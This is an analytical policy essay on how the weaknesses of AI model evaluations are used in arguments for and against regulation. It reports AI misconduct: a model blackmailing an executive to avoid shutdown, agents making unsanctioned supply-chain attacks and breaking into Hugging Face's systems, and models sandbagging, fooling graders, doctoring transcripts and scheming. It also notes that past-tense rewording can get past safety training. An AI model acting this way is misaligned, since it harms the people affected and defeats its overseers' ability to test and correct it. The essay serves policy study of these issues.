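# How doubts about AI model evaluations are used for and against regulation

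## What model evaluations measure and where they fail

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release. Companies and governments base release decisions partly on the results, and a few jurisdictions have begun to write testing into law. The tests are unreliable, which hardly anyone in the field disputes, but people disagree about what this means for regulation. Some conclude that governments must act before the tests are trustworthy. Others conclude that rules built on tests cannot work. Still others want rules designed first to produce better evidence.

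### Three kinds of test

Evaluators use tests of ability to find out whether a model can do a given task at all. In one such test, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey guided by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Many tests of ability are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring key, so that anyone can compare models. Uplift studies take more work and measure how much a model improves a person's performance. Researchers give some people the model and others only the internet, set them all the same task, and compare their results.

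A test of behaviour examines what a model does when it has a choice. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a well-known example from the AI company Anthropic. Researchers placed a model in a simulated company and let it read invented emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) separates ability from behaviour and points out that a model's ability to complete a task is a poor guide to when it will attempt it. A model may also attempt tasks that it does badly.

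Developers use safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers, to keep people from using some of its abilities. Evaluators test these safeguards by attacking them. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its testers take to find a universal jailbreak, which is a way past the safeguards that works across many requests. According to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, safeguards were improving, but the institute had still found some way past them on every system it had tested.

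None of these tests measures the harm itself. For biological weapons, CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, describes the usual measures as proxies, such as whether the model can supply relevant information or shortens the time people need to plan an attack on paper. Bengio and colleagues point out that a realistic study of weapons work could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Every result therefore needs a further argument linking the proxy to the danger, and much of the dispute over regulation is about that link.

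### Who runs the tests

Developers do much of the testing, since they have access to the model first and know the most about it. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, in which a company typically states which safeguards it will add once its models reach a given level of ability. A test result can therefore trigger promised safeguards, though the company usually wrote the promise, chose the test and graded the results itself.

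Outside evaluators, such as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, have less of a stake in the results than developers do, but also less access to the model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported their complaints in July. Some testers had days before a release where they once had weeks. Often they shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage cap. Companies gave access voluntarily, so testers had to "stay on their good side", as former METR researcher Lawrence Chan put it. By the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, amid questions about both the science and the evaluators' independence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) appeared after key companies had committed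 to giving outsiders access, and its title is a fair warning against treating that commitment as evidence in itself.

Government institutes also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute has evaluated leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and runs all three kinds of test. In September 2026 it published a test of behaviour in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working inside simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other software depends on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

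Testers' access to a model matters most when they find no risks. Bengio and colleagues warn that the absence of identified risks does not mean the risks are low, because testers often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources. A clean result is weak evidence if the team had four days and a usage cap, but a reader who sees only the result cannot tell whether the team had that or four months.

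### Five ways a result can mislead

A test for danger can pass a dangerous model, which is a false negative, or fail a harmless one, which is a false positive. In a test of dangerous ability, a high score means the model fails.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test reveals and the ability a skilled, well-funded user could bring out. Testers who put too little effort into elicitation underestimate what a model can do. Outsiders who gave some models better supporting software have reportedly found more hacking ability than pre-release tests had shown.

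Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, by the model or by its developer's design. For instance, a developer could train a model to do badly on questions that a regulator is known to use. More effort by testers usually narrows an elicitation gap, but it may do much less against sandbagging, because the model or its developer is working against them.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, which may change how it behaves. The usual worry is that a model behaves well in tests and worse in real use. In principle, the opposite can also happen. A model that takes a staged scenario for fiction might play the villain in it, but never do so when handling a real company's email.

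Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score on that test. The inflated score makes the model look more dangerous than it is if the test measures dangerous abilities, but safer than it is if the test measures safe conduct, such as refusing harmful requests.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A written quiz on virology may overstate the danger, since knowing the answers is not enough to grow a virus. It may also understate the danger if the real help lies in troubleshooting over several weeks, which no quiz captures. The multiple-choice format also distorts results, because a model can often reach the right option by a shortcut.

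| Weakness | What goes wrong | Error it pushes towards |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation gap | Testers draw out less than a determined user could | False negative |
| Sandbagging | The model underperforms on purpose or by design | False negative |
| Evaluation awareness | The model behaves differently because it recognises a test | Either; the main worry is a false negative |
| Contamination | The model has already seen the questions or answers | False positive in tests of dangerous ability; false negative where high marks mean safety |
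| Weak construct validity | The test measures something other than the danger | Either |

The table shows whether each factor raises or lowers a score but not by how much, so nobody can add up the rows to tell whether a given score is too high or too low.

### One score, two readings

Suppose a developer has promised strong safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more on a 100-question test about troubleshooting dangerous laboratory work. Its new model scores 56%.

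A health-security official treats the 56% result as a minimum. The testers had a week and used ordinary prompts, and the model may have performed below its ability. The official expects that a hostile group with months, better tools and the means to train the model further would get more out of it, and that its score could easily be above 60%. If the company is wrong about this, many people may die. The official cannot rule that out and so wants the safeguards in place now.

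A lawyer for a rival developer, who expects to face the same rule next year, objects that the test questions may have been circulating online for months and that answering written questions is not laboratory work. Nobody has shown that danger begins at 60%, or at any other score. The lawyer concludes that the result proves nothing, that a score of 64% would have proved nothing either, and that a law imposing duties based on such a score would be arbitrary.

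Both supporters and opponents of regulation can cite even ordinary sampling error. On 100 questions, a score of 56% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so it is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 66%. A test of 1,000 questions would cut the margin to about three points, but it would not fix the five weaknesses in the table, which bias the score however many questions there are.

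The official and the lawyer both think the test is poor. The official relies on the elicitation gap and sandbagging, and the lawyer on contamination and construct validity, but each could accept everything the other says about the test without changing sides. They disagree about the burden of proof, because the official wants the developer to lose when the evidence is inconclusive and the lawyer wants the regulator to.

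Both readings have implications that the people using them may not want. "We cannot rule it out" would also be strictly true of a model that scored 20%, so the official needs to explain how large a doubt must be to justify action. If the lawyer is right that the test proves nothing, then the 56% is no evidence of safety, and the developer cannot use it to reassure the public. The official's wording is easier to defend, though, because completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, provided that nobody leaked the answers, while failing shows only that this attempt failed. Bengio and colleagues accordingly find that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a given task. Evaluators can therefore seldom rule a capability out, so the official's statement is honest but does little to distinguish one model from another.

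Some developers have strengthened safeguards without definitive evidence that a model was dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its testing had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's thresholds for help with weapons, but the company could not rule out that further testing would find some, so it applied its stricter safeguards. OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking, calling this a "precautionary approach" in the absence of "definitive evidence". Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning under the company's own framework. All three companies acted under policies they had written themselves, so their decisions do not show that they would accept a government imposing safeguards on the same evidence.

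### The evidence dilemma

This leaves governments facing what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to two causes. The first is a gap in the science, since researchers cannot reliably predict what a new model will do or explain why it did it. The second is that developers hold information outsiders lack about training data, safety problems found during development, and the results of internal tests. The dilemma is made worse because major legislation typically takes years, while the best systems improve from month to month.

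Stated this way, the dilemma gives no reason to risk one mistake over the other, because it doesn't include how likely or how serious either would be. It also leaves open how much waiting would help. If the missing evidence is in company files, a legislature won't get it just by waiting.

The same authors call the distance between tests and real use the "evaluation gap" and give three reasons for it. First, many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they claim to measure. Second, good benchmark results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. In one study, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Third, testers cannot foresee every failure. For example, rewording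 a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get around some safety training.

An advocate of early action and an opponent of test-based rules can both cite the "evaluation gap" accurately and mean opposite things by it, because the term covers errors in both directions. When Bengio and colleagues discuss usefulness, the gap means that tests overstate what models can do. One coding agent, for example, wrote programs that worked but needed a good deal of human repair before anyone could use them in a real project. When they discuss loss of human control, the concern is that tests miss dangerous abilities. On hacking, they list errors of both kinds. On biological and chemical weapons, they say it is unclear whether tests overestimate or underestimate the risk, partly because evaluators tend to examine one tool at a time and a weapons project might combine several.

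The paper draws on evidence published before December 2025. Models have advanced considerably since then, but its account of the tests is less dated. Axios reported in July 2026 that evaluators had benchmarks that were too easy for the newest models, and that models were getting better at noticing when they were being tested.

The report makes no recommendation about what governments should do. It sets out to synthesise evidence and states that it is not prescriptive, and the international panel that advised on it endorses no particular regulatory approach. Others have called for action. India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in a foreword to the report that the gaps in evidence "must be addressed alongside innovation". *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the report's findings in support of an emerging consensus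 that the gap "must be promptly closed".

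## The case for precaution

The health-security official who wanted safeguards for a model that scored 56% was relying on an argument that researchers, executives and at least one White House adviser have made in public. None of them sets it out in quite this form, but the steps are roughly these:

1. Advanced AI could cause harm that is grave and hard to reverse.
2. A test can show that a model is dangerous, but no test can show that it is safe.
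3. Tests are losing reliability as models improve.
4. So the developer should carry the burden of proof. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer must hold the model back or add protection.

### How well the premises hold

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), the gravest examples given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, are biological weapons that could threaten millions of people and AI systems whose misbehaviour could threaten humanity itself. Some harms would be harder to reverse than others. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) compares biology with computer security, where Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials that spring because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Companies such as Mozilla got private access to Mythos and patched their own code before attackers could exploit the flaws. Defences against biological threats,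 such as vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment, take far longer to prepare. Harm is also harder to reverse when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because nobody can take them back. The first premise is therefore strong for biology and for openly published models, and weaker for dangers that defenders can fix within weeks.

The second premise is that a model's success on a test proves it has an ability, but a failure proves little. Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that even a success may prove less than this. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models now do well on most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it does not think those scores make a strong case that the risk is high either. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more,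 and the results were still ambiguous, especially since more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended. The argument for precaution still holds, because it needs only the claim that tests cannot show safety, but its supporters cannot treat a high score on a quick test as proof of danger.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, gave the fullest case for the third premise to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives three reasons to expect that people will get worse at noticing misbehaviour. Models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them. Their written reasoning, which researchers have been able to read for signs of trouble, is becoming less informative. And models are becoming very good at hacking, which includes fooling the systems that grade them and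 doctoring the transcripts of what they did. Kokotajlo concluded that behaviour in evaluations will soon provide "almost no evidence" about behaviour in novel situations. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, answered "minus 12 months" when a senator at the same hearing asked how soon AI systems might start to communicate in ways that people cannot follow.

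Most of this concerns tests of behaviour rather than capability. A model that correctly troubleshoots a virology protocol can do so whether or not it knows it is being tested, so evaluation awareness does not discredit a high score. It could discredit a low one if models began to sandbag. "Almost no evidence" is also a forecast, and experiments have to measure how far models already behave differently under test. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) raises the separate problem that evaluations of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". That would be true even if every model behaved naturally in every test.

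Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them. *After Mythos*, a national security memo by Rosen and Covino, lists many of the same weaknesses but recommends fairly mild remedies. It calls for the government to fund research on evaluation and accredit outside auditors. Some advocates of precaution suspect that calls for more evidence are a delaying tactic, but that suspicion doesn't show that Rosen and Covino made a logical error.

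The argument about the burden of proof also needs the premise that mistakenly holding back a harmless model does much less harm than mistakenly releasing a dangerous one. The senators discussed this for part of the hearing. Joni Ernst, a Republican, objected that "if we pause, we're not going to see China pause", and the Democrat Gary Peters worried about the same competitive disadvantage. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly restricts the internet would let rogue AI agents run loose. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports a further reply, that slower American research could also slow China's most advanced AI. If so, restraint would do less harm than Ernst fears. But nobody in these exchanges estimated the harm from either mistake, and the argument needs at least a rough estimate of both.

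### What each advocate asks for

Hobbhahn asked Congress mainly for better evidence. His organisation studies what it calls scheming, which *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) describes as models knowingly deceiving humans to pursue their own goals. According to LaCasse, he wanted a law requiring "embedded evaluations", in which qualified independent researchers test a model throughout its development with the same access as an employee. He also wanted to require monitoring and control, and reasoning that humans can read.

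The case for embedding outside evaluators within AI developers is that a test just before release comes too late. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught an incident like this, which arose much earlier in development. In May Apollo Research (2026) had also warned that without deeper access outsiders might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control, which could undermine the laws of the EU, California and New York. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. Still, its demand is modest in that a developer could admit the evaluators, receive an inconclusive report and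 release the model anyway.

Amodei goes further and wants mandatory testing by a qualified third party for every model above a threshold of computing power, in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a release, though only over those four risks and with protections against political favouritism. He bases the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States.

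Amodei describes this scheme in two ways that differ on who bears the burden of proof. He first writes that the government should block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which would require the developer to show that its model meets them. In his list of proposals, the government may act if it finds, in light of the third-party assessment, that the model presents "unacceptable risks", which would require the government to show that it does. An inconclusive result would therefore stop a model only under the first wording. This difference could decide many cases, since Anthropic itself reports ambiguous results in biology.

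His reasons are also less precautionary than the rules he proposes. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, and that legislation written then might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. He asks for more now because "the risks are clearly here", with Mythos as his main example. He is appealing to evidence that now exists, whereas a purely precautionary argument would have supported binding rules in 2023 as well. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. If true, the accusation would be a good reason to watch who writes the standards, but it would not affect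 the quality of the tests.

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, used the strongest language. According to Fortune (2026), he said on 6 May 2026 that the administration was studying an order under which future models that might create vulnerabilities would be released only after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Read literally, this would put the whole burden of proof on the developer.

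The draft order made cooperation voluntary for AI companies, and President Trump cancelled it an hour before he was due to sign, saying it might slow innovation, as Tech Policy Press recounts. He signed another order on 2 June, less than two weeks later, according to Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, answered fears of an "FDA for AI" by pointing out that the new order "expressly forbids" new licensing, NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reported.

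The comparison with drugs is less demanding than Hassett made it sound. Drug regulators approve a medicine if its benefits outweigh its harms for a stated group of patients, without requiring proof that it is harmless. They approve chemotherapy on this basis, though it can make patients very ill. They can make this judgment because trials measure what happens to patients, whereas a test of an AI model measures a proxy. Drug approval is also slow. Amodei says it typically takes seven to eight years, partly because regulators assume that a candidate often won't work and often has serious safety problems. In the same essay, he asks them to relax that assumption for drugs that AI helps to design. An AI model that waited so long would be many generations out of date. The practice of making applicants argue for a particular use does carry over to AI.

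Kokotajlo's demands, by contrast, hardly depend on tests. He wants companies to disclose far more, and LaCasse lists incident logs and the division of computing power between alignment research and other work among the things outsiders should see. Kokotajlo also wants the government to steer computing power away from automating AI research. He cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower figure. A regulator could check such a limit from a company's records. The limit would apply even to a developer whose models had passed every test, so it is in some ways harsher than Hassett's rule. The case for it depends on a forecast instead of test results. Kokotajlo guesses that there is about a 50% chance that companies will automate the whole research process by the end of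 2028. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% has little reason to accept the limit, however bad the tests are.

### Precaution inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI acted on a version of the argument in 2025, when they strengthened safeguards without definitive evidence of danger. In May Anthropic applied the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards from its Responsible Scaling Policy to Claude Opus 4. These safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. They tighten security against theft of the model's weights and add classifiers, which are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. In July OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

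In both cases, the developer bore the burden of proof and released the model. Doubt led the companies to add some filters and extra security, which Anthropic later described as feasible at reasonable cost. These decisions are good evidence that a company can act on doubt without stopping work, but they reveal little about what it would do if acting on doubt meant giving up a release.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, citing doubts about evaluation among its reasons. Models had come close to its thresholds, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed them because the science of evaluation was not developed enough to provide "dispositive answers". Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act too, but it wrote that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case". It also cited a political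 climate hostile to regulation and the likelihood that no company could meet the requirements for more advanced models on its own. For instance, the research organisation RAND had judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Anthropic then made four smaller revisions by July. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but says that it cannot commit to following all the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the rest went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

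In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the commitments Anthropic had abandoned included one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, was more sympathetic. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises the company would not follow in practice. It also valued the new public risk reports, though these still rely largely on what the company chooses to report, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That exception did not depend on doubts about tests.

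In 2025 doubt about tests led Anthropic to add safeguards, and in 2026 the same doubt helped to justify looser promises. The most likely explanation is that filters cost a company little, while a pause could threaten its place in the market. Supporters of regulation can fairly conclude that voluntary precaution will fail when it becomes expensive, which is when it would matter most. A law could remove the competitive problem among the companies it covers, but it could not make a developer meet a security standard that nobody yet knows how to meet.

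### Does the rule forbid every model?

A law could forbid developers to release a model until they have shown it to be safe. If no test can show that, no developer can comply. The law would then block the model that scored 56%, but also one that scored 20% and one weaker than models already on sale. Better arguments about the weakness of tests weaken the case for such a law, because each removes another way for a developer to show that a model is safe. Anyone who welcomes that result should argue for a ban directly, but none of the four advocates above asked for one.

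One way to handle doubt is for a developer that cannot rule out a danger to add safeguards, with stronger ones for worse dangers. Anthropic's recommendations follow this approach. For models that could help people with a basic technical education make known chemical or biological weapons, a developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. For models that could stand in for the world's few leading specialists in designing new weapons, the argument must also cover well-funded teams, and the weights need much better protection against theft. A developer could meet the "significantly more likely" standard without proving that nothing will go wrong.

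Safeguards also need testing, though, and those tests cannot prove them perfect either. Since the UK's AI Security Institute has so far got past the safeguards on every system it has tested, a sensible rule would be based on how much time and skill a jailbreak takes, not on whether one exists. Graded safeguards also do little for openly published models, because attackers can remove the safeguards. Leicht and Phillips-Robins acknowledge that the threshold for clearing such a model may be "prohibitively high". The objection therefore still largely applies to the most capable open models.

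A government could also hold a model back for a fixed time, which makes sense when defenders have useful work to finish before the release. Defenders may have needed only a few weeks to patch the flaws that Mythos found. A hold of the same length would do little against a new pathogen, and waiting for better evidence may not help either, as Anthropic's laboratory trial showed. If the evidence is just as unclear when the hold ends, the government still has to decide against one side, and renewing the hold each time would amount to a ban.

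The third reply draws on safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence can include much more than test scores. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong evaluations suggest it has no tendency to do so, that it never tried during use inside the company, and that someone would detect it if it reasoned about trying. Only the second claim rests mainly on the usual kind of test. The others depend on training records, logs and monitoring.

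This is a real improvement, but the claims depend on one another. A clean log is evidence of safety only if the monitors would have caught an attempt, and Hobbhahn told the senators that researchers have no reliable technical solution for monitoring reasoning that humans cannot read. A regulator who insisted on certainty about all four claims might end up forbidding every advanced model after all. The regulator would have to accept less than certainty, and somebody would have to decide how strong a case must be. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is, and would have third parties judge. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect some form of government review to be necessary, but warn that an arbitrary process with "unknown standards" is unlikely to make anyone reliably safer.

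Hassett's argument is defensible only in a narrower form. When there is some positive sign that a model is approaching a named danger, the developer would have to either add safeguards that match the danger or convince an independent reviewer, under published standards, that the model doesn't need them. The strictest requirements would apply to steps that nobody can undo, above all publishing the weights of a model that might help with biological weapons. A model that scored 20% would normally be exempt, because the mere possibility of danger is not a sign of it. This is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, except that an outsider would check the reasoning and the company could not drop the rule when its rivals ignored it.

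The narrower rule depends on tests being poor but not worthless. If Kokotajlo is right that evaluations of behaviour will soon reveal almost nothing, a scheming model will show no sign of scheming in testing, and the rule will never apply to it. Guarding against that danger would require a trigger other than a test score, such as an incident in the company's own logs or the amount of computing power going into automated AI research.

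## The case that the rules cannot work

Many opponents of test-based regulation agree with its supporters about the weaknesses of the tests. They raise four different objections, which letters to legislators tend to run together:

- Prematurity: the science of evaluation is too young to write into law.
- Wrong object: harm depends on who uses a model and where, so no test of the model alone can show that it is safe.
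- Arbitrariness: when nobody agrees on what a result means, officials and favoured evaluators can read it as they please.
- False alarms: inflated scores would burden useful models, especially openly published ones, without making anyone safer.

These objections partly conflict. Better tests would eventually answer the objection that the rules are premature, but not the objection that testing the model is a mistake in principle. A fixed passing score would leave officials less room for arbitrary decisions, but it would also write immature science into law.

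### Prematurity and California's SB 1047

In 2024 California came close to regulating the most expensive AI models. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to adopt a safety protocol with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have had to submit their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models under their direct control.

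Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, objected in a letter to Wiener on 7 August that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind the bill were "significantly underdeveloped" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Her best point, about liability, was that the bill relied on guidance from industry and the federal standards agency that did not yet exist, and that no developer could use a standardised evaluation to establish with confidence that a system could cause the harms the bill named. If she was right, a company could have broken the law with no reliable way of finding out beforehand. A week later, Lofgren and other California Democrats in Congress wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

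Anthropic's objection carries more weight because the company thought the danger was real. Anthropic (2024) told a legislative committee in July that AI systems would probably be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to prevent it. But it opposed letting the state sue developers before any harm had occurred. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and the company still found many ambiguities when it applied the policy to a single product launch. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that state agencies would be wrong about what prevents catastrophes and would lock the industry into poor practices.

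Anthropic proposed that the law require developers to publish a safety protocol but let them decide what it contained. The state could punish a company that lied about its protocol or failed to implement it. After a catastrophe, the quality of the protocol would help determine whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators accepted some of this. They dropped a planned new regulator and limited enforcement before harm occurred, and Anthropic responded with what Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) called cautious support. In an August letter, Anthropic (2024) still complained that the attorney general could seek court orders to enforce the whole bill before anyone had suffered harm.

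Liability after the event avoids relying on immature tests, because a court would know what had gone wrong. But it works worst for the largest harms. No company could compensate for mass casualties, and a company that would go bankrupt after a thousand deaths has no further financial reason to prevent a million. Anthropic also made an exception for "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety", where it would let the state act before any harm occurred. The state would need a way to recognise such a risk, and a test is one of the few available.

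Governor Gavin Newsom rejected the bill on 29 September in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", but much of his message was about which systems the bill covered. He objected that it applied only to the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The worry about small models is, if anything, a reason to test more of them. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that any framework should be based on empirical data.

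It is reasonable to object that it is too early to write a passing score into a statute. If California had chosen a quick biology quiz in 2024, it might now be stuck with a test on which nearly every leading model does well. The objection is much weaker against requiring companies to run tests and report the results. Reporting can be useful even when the tests are poor, because it would help researchers find out how poor they are. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, made roughly this distinction. It argued that the law should make companies write plans, evaluate their models regularly and keep their promises, but that it was too early to set particular danger thresholds in law. It also warned that if legislators waited until a model had crossed a dangerous line, passing a law might take another 24 months.

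California has since moved in this direction. Newsom convened a working group of academics and other experts, and Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53. The California State Senate described the bill as turning the companies' voluntary testing commitments into law. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it, citing the lessons of SB 1047.

Those who think the science is premature can reply that reporting has its own dangers. Newsom feared that SB 1047 would give the public a "false sense of security", and a reassuring score from a bad test could do the same. An alarming score could push an agency to act on evidence it knows is weak. These dangers are a good reason to make developers report how long the testers had, what access they got and how hard they tried, along with the score, but they hardly justify keeping the results private.

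"Not yet" also applies only to a particular date, so anyone who says it should say what would count as ready. Neither Lofgren nor Newsom did. The tests still have large gaps. In September 2026 Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many evaluations leave out how often models create software vulnerabilities and how much their responses vary. But by then Amodei was asking for the government to have the power to block releases, because the evidence of danger had grown stronger even though the tests had not matured.

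### Testing the wrong object

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, think more mature tests would not be enough. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying who will use it and for what. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or file. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline at work, while the harm is in the web page or attachment, which the model never sees. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They make the same argument about biology. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist would need to ask is about synthetic biology in general, and a model that refused all such questions would be useless to honest biologists.

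A safeguard inside the model will therefore tend to block too much or too little. Better testing cannot fix this, because the missing information is about the user and isn't in the model. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. But they see no point in testing whether a model can be misused, since "the answer is always yes".

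They do want testers to attack models, though, to warn defenders early about what criminals and hostile states can newly do. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that builds the most powerful attack it can may discover a danger it cannot fix. Their argument rules out certifying a model as safe, but a regulator could accept all of it and still require tests of what a model can do.

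In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose that regulators focus much more on how people use AI than on how companies develop it. They would place the main defences against misuse where attacks arrive: email filters and browser protections for phishing, and checks on who buys dangerous materials and equipment for biological weapons. They call this approach resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm. They also favour transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research into how attackers actually use AI. They oppose bans on open models and licences for building or distributing powerful ones, partly because the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread.

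They are less opposed to testing before release than this might suggest. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it acts on anticipated harm, falls on people not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They consider voluntary evaluations before release fairly mild by these criteria, and think such evaluations could give defenders time to prepare. They doubt that stricter controls can achieve much more, since openly published models are only months behind the best closed ones.

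Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some protections make sense at the level of the model and others do not, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. This seems right. Phishing suits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because writing a plausible email takes no rare skill. But if attackers mainly lack a weapons specialist's knowledge, a regulator can learn a good deal by testing whether a model can supply it, even without knowing anything about the user. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that an attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how (skill that people acquire through practice), and that governments can start guarding these steps now. Governments can control materials and equipment, but a model that is good at troubleshooting laboratory work might provide the know-how.

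Resilience also requires a competent government. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States has underinvested in resilience, and that the federal government has taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides support. A fair comparison is between flawed testing and the resilience that governments are likely to deliver, which may be little. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, another Knight paper, finds many criticisms of model-centred rules compelling but does not try to settle the debate.

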